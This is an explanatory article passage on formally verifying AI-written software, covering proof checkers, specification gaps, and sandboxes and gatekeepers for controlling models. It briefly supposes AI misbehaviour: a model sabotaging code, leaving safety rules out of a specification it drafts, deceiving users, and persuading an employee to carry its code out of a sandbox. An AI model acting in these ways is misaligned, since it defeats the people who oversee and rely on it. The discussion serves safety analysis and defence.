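These limits make the comparison with seL4 uneven. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file could pass the test that most of the 123 libraries passed. Claude proved more in at least one case, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression program follows its written standard. Experts still save a great deal of labour because they no longer have to write each proof by hand.

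Progress has also been fast. In late 2025, the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported that off-the-shelf models completed 27% of a set of verified-programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A year later, Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17 million lines long.

No person could read proofs of this length, so a program checks them instead. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker itself can contain bugs, so mathematicians compare several versions written in different programming languages (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

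### What the checker cannot catch

A checker can't determine whether the specification is the right one. Anthropic tested how much this matters with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was meant to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rule from the code and then reason informally about whether the code obeyed it, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. In this test, at least, working out the rule was harder than finding where the code broke it.

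Faults can also lie outside the verified part of a system. The blog kirancodes describes a compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 GB gives back the original. The blogger had a Claude agent attack the program over a weekend, using more than 105 million test runs. The agent found a buffer overflow, a serious memory error, in the Lean software that the program runs on. The proof was correct but did not cover that software.

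A proof that the original data can be recovered also doesn't show that a program compresses anything, because a program that left the data unchanged would meet the same specification. Engineers therefore need other specifications. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start to use an application.

### Guarantees about AI's work and about the AI

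All of these proofs are about things that an AI system wrote. If a checker confirms that a program has no memory errors, that result holds whether the model that wrote the program was honest, confused or trying to sabotage it. This is an advantage over testing a model's character, because a model can't get a false proof past a sound checker by recognising that it is being tested.

However, it protects people only against what the specification rules out. A program with no memory errors might still send a hospital's records to a stranger. If the same model also drafts the specification, it could leave out the rule that would have exposed the problem. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people audit them. The May 2026 plan also lists as an open question how far this approach depends on the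 models being aligned and reliable.

Guaranteeing the safety of the AI itself would require proving, for example, that a language model will never deceive its users. Nobody has a precise definition of deception that covers every conversation, or a verifier that could handle the largest models. A gatekeeper avoids part of the problem by checking each action before it takes effect, so nobody has to analyze the model's internal workings. But this works only where engineers can specify which actions are safe, which they may be able to do for a grid controller but not for a general-purpose assistant.

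Engineers can already prove that a model produced a particular reply, though not that the reply is harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, but running the model this way takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as usual. An outside assessor could use the method to confirm that a company's customers are getting the model the assessor tested.

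Proofs about ordinary software may still help control an AI system that nobody can verify. If engineers proved that a sandbox blocks every outside connection, the proof would apply to whatever model ran inside it. A laboratory could then make a much stronger argument that the model can't attack other computers directly. The proof would not rule out the model persuading an employee to carry its code out.
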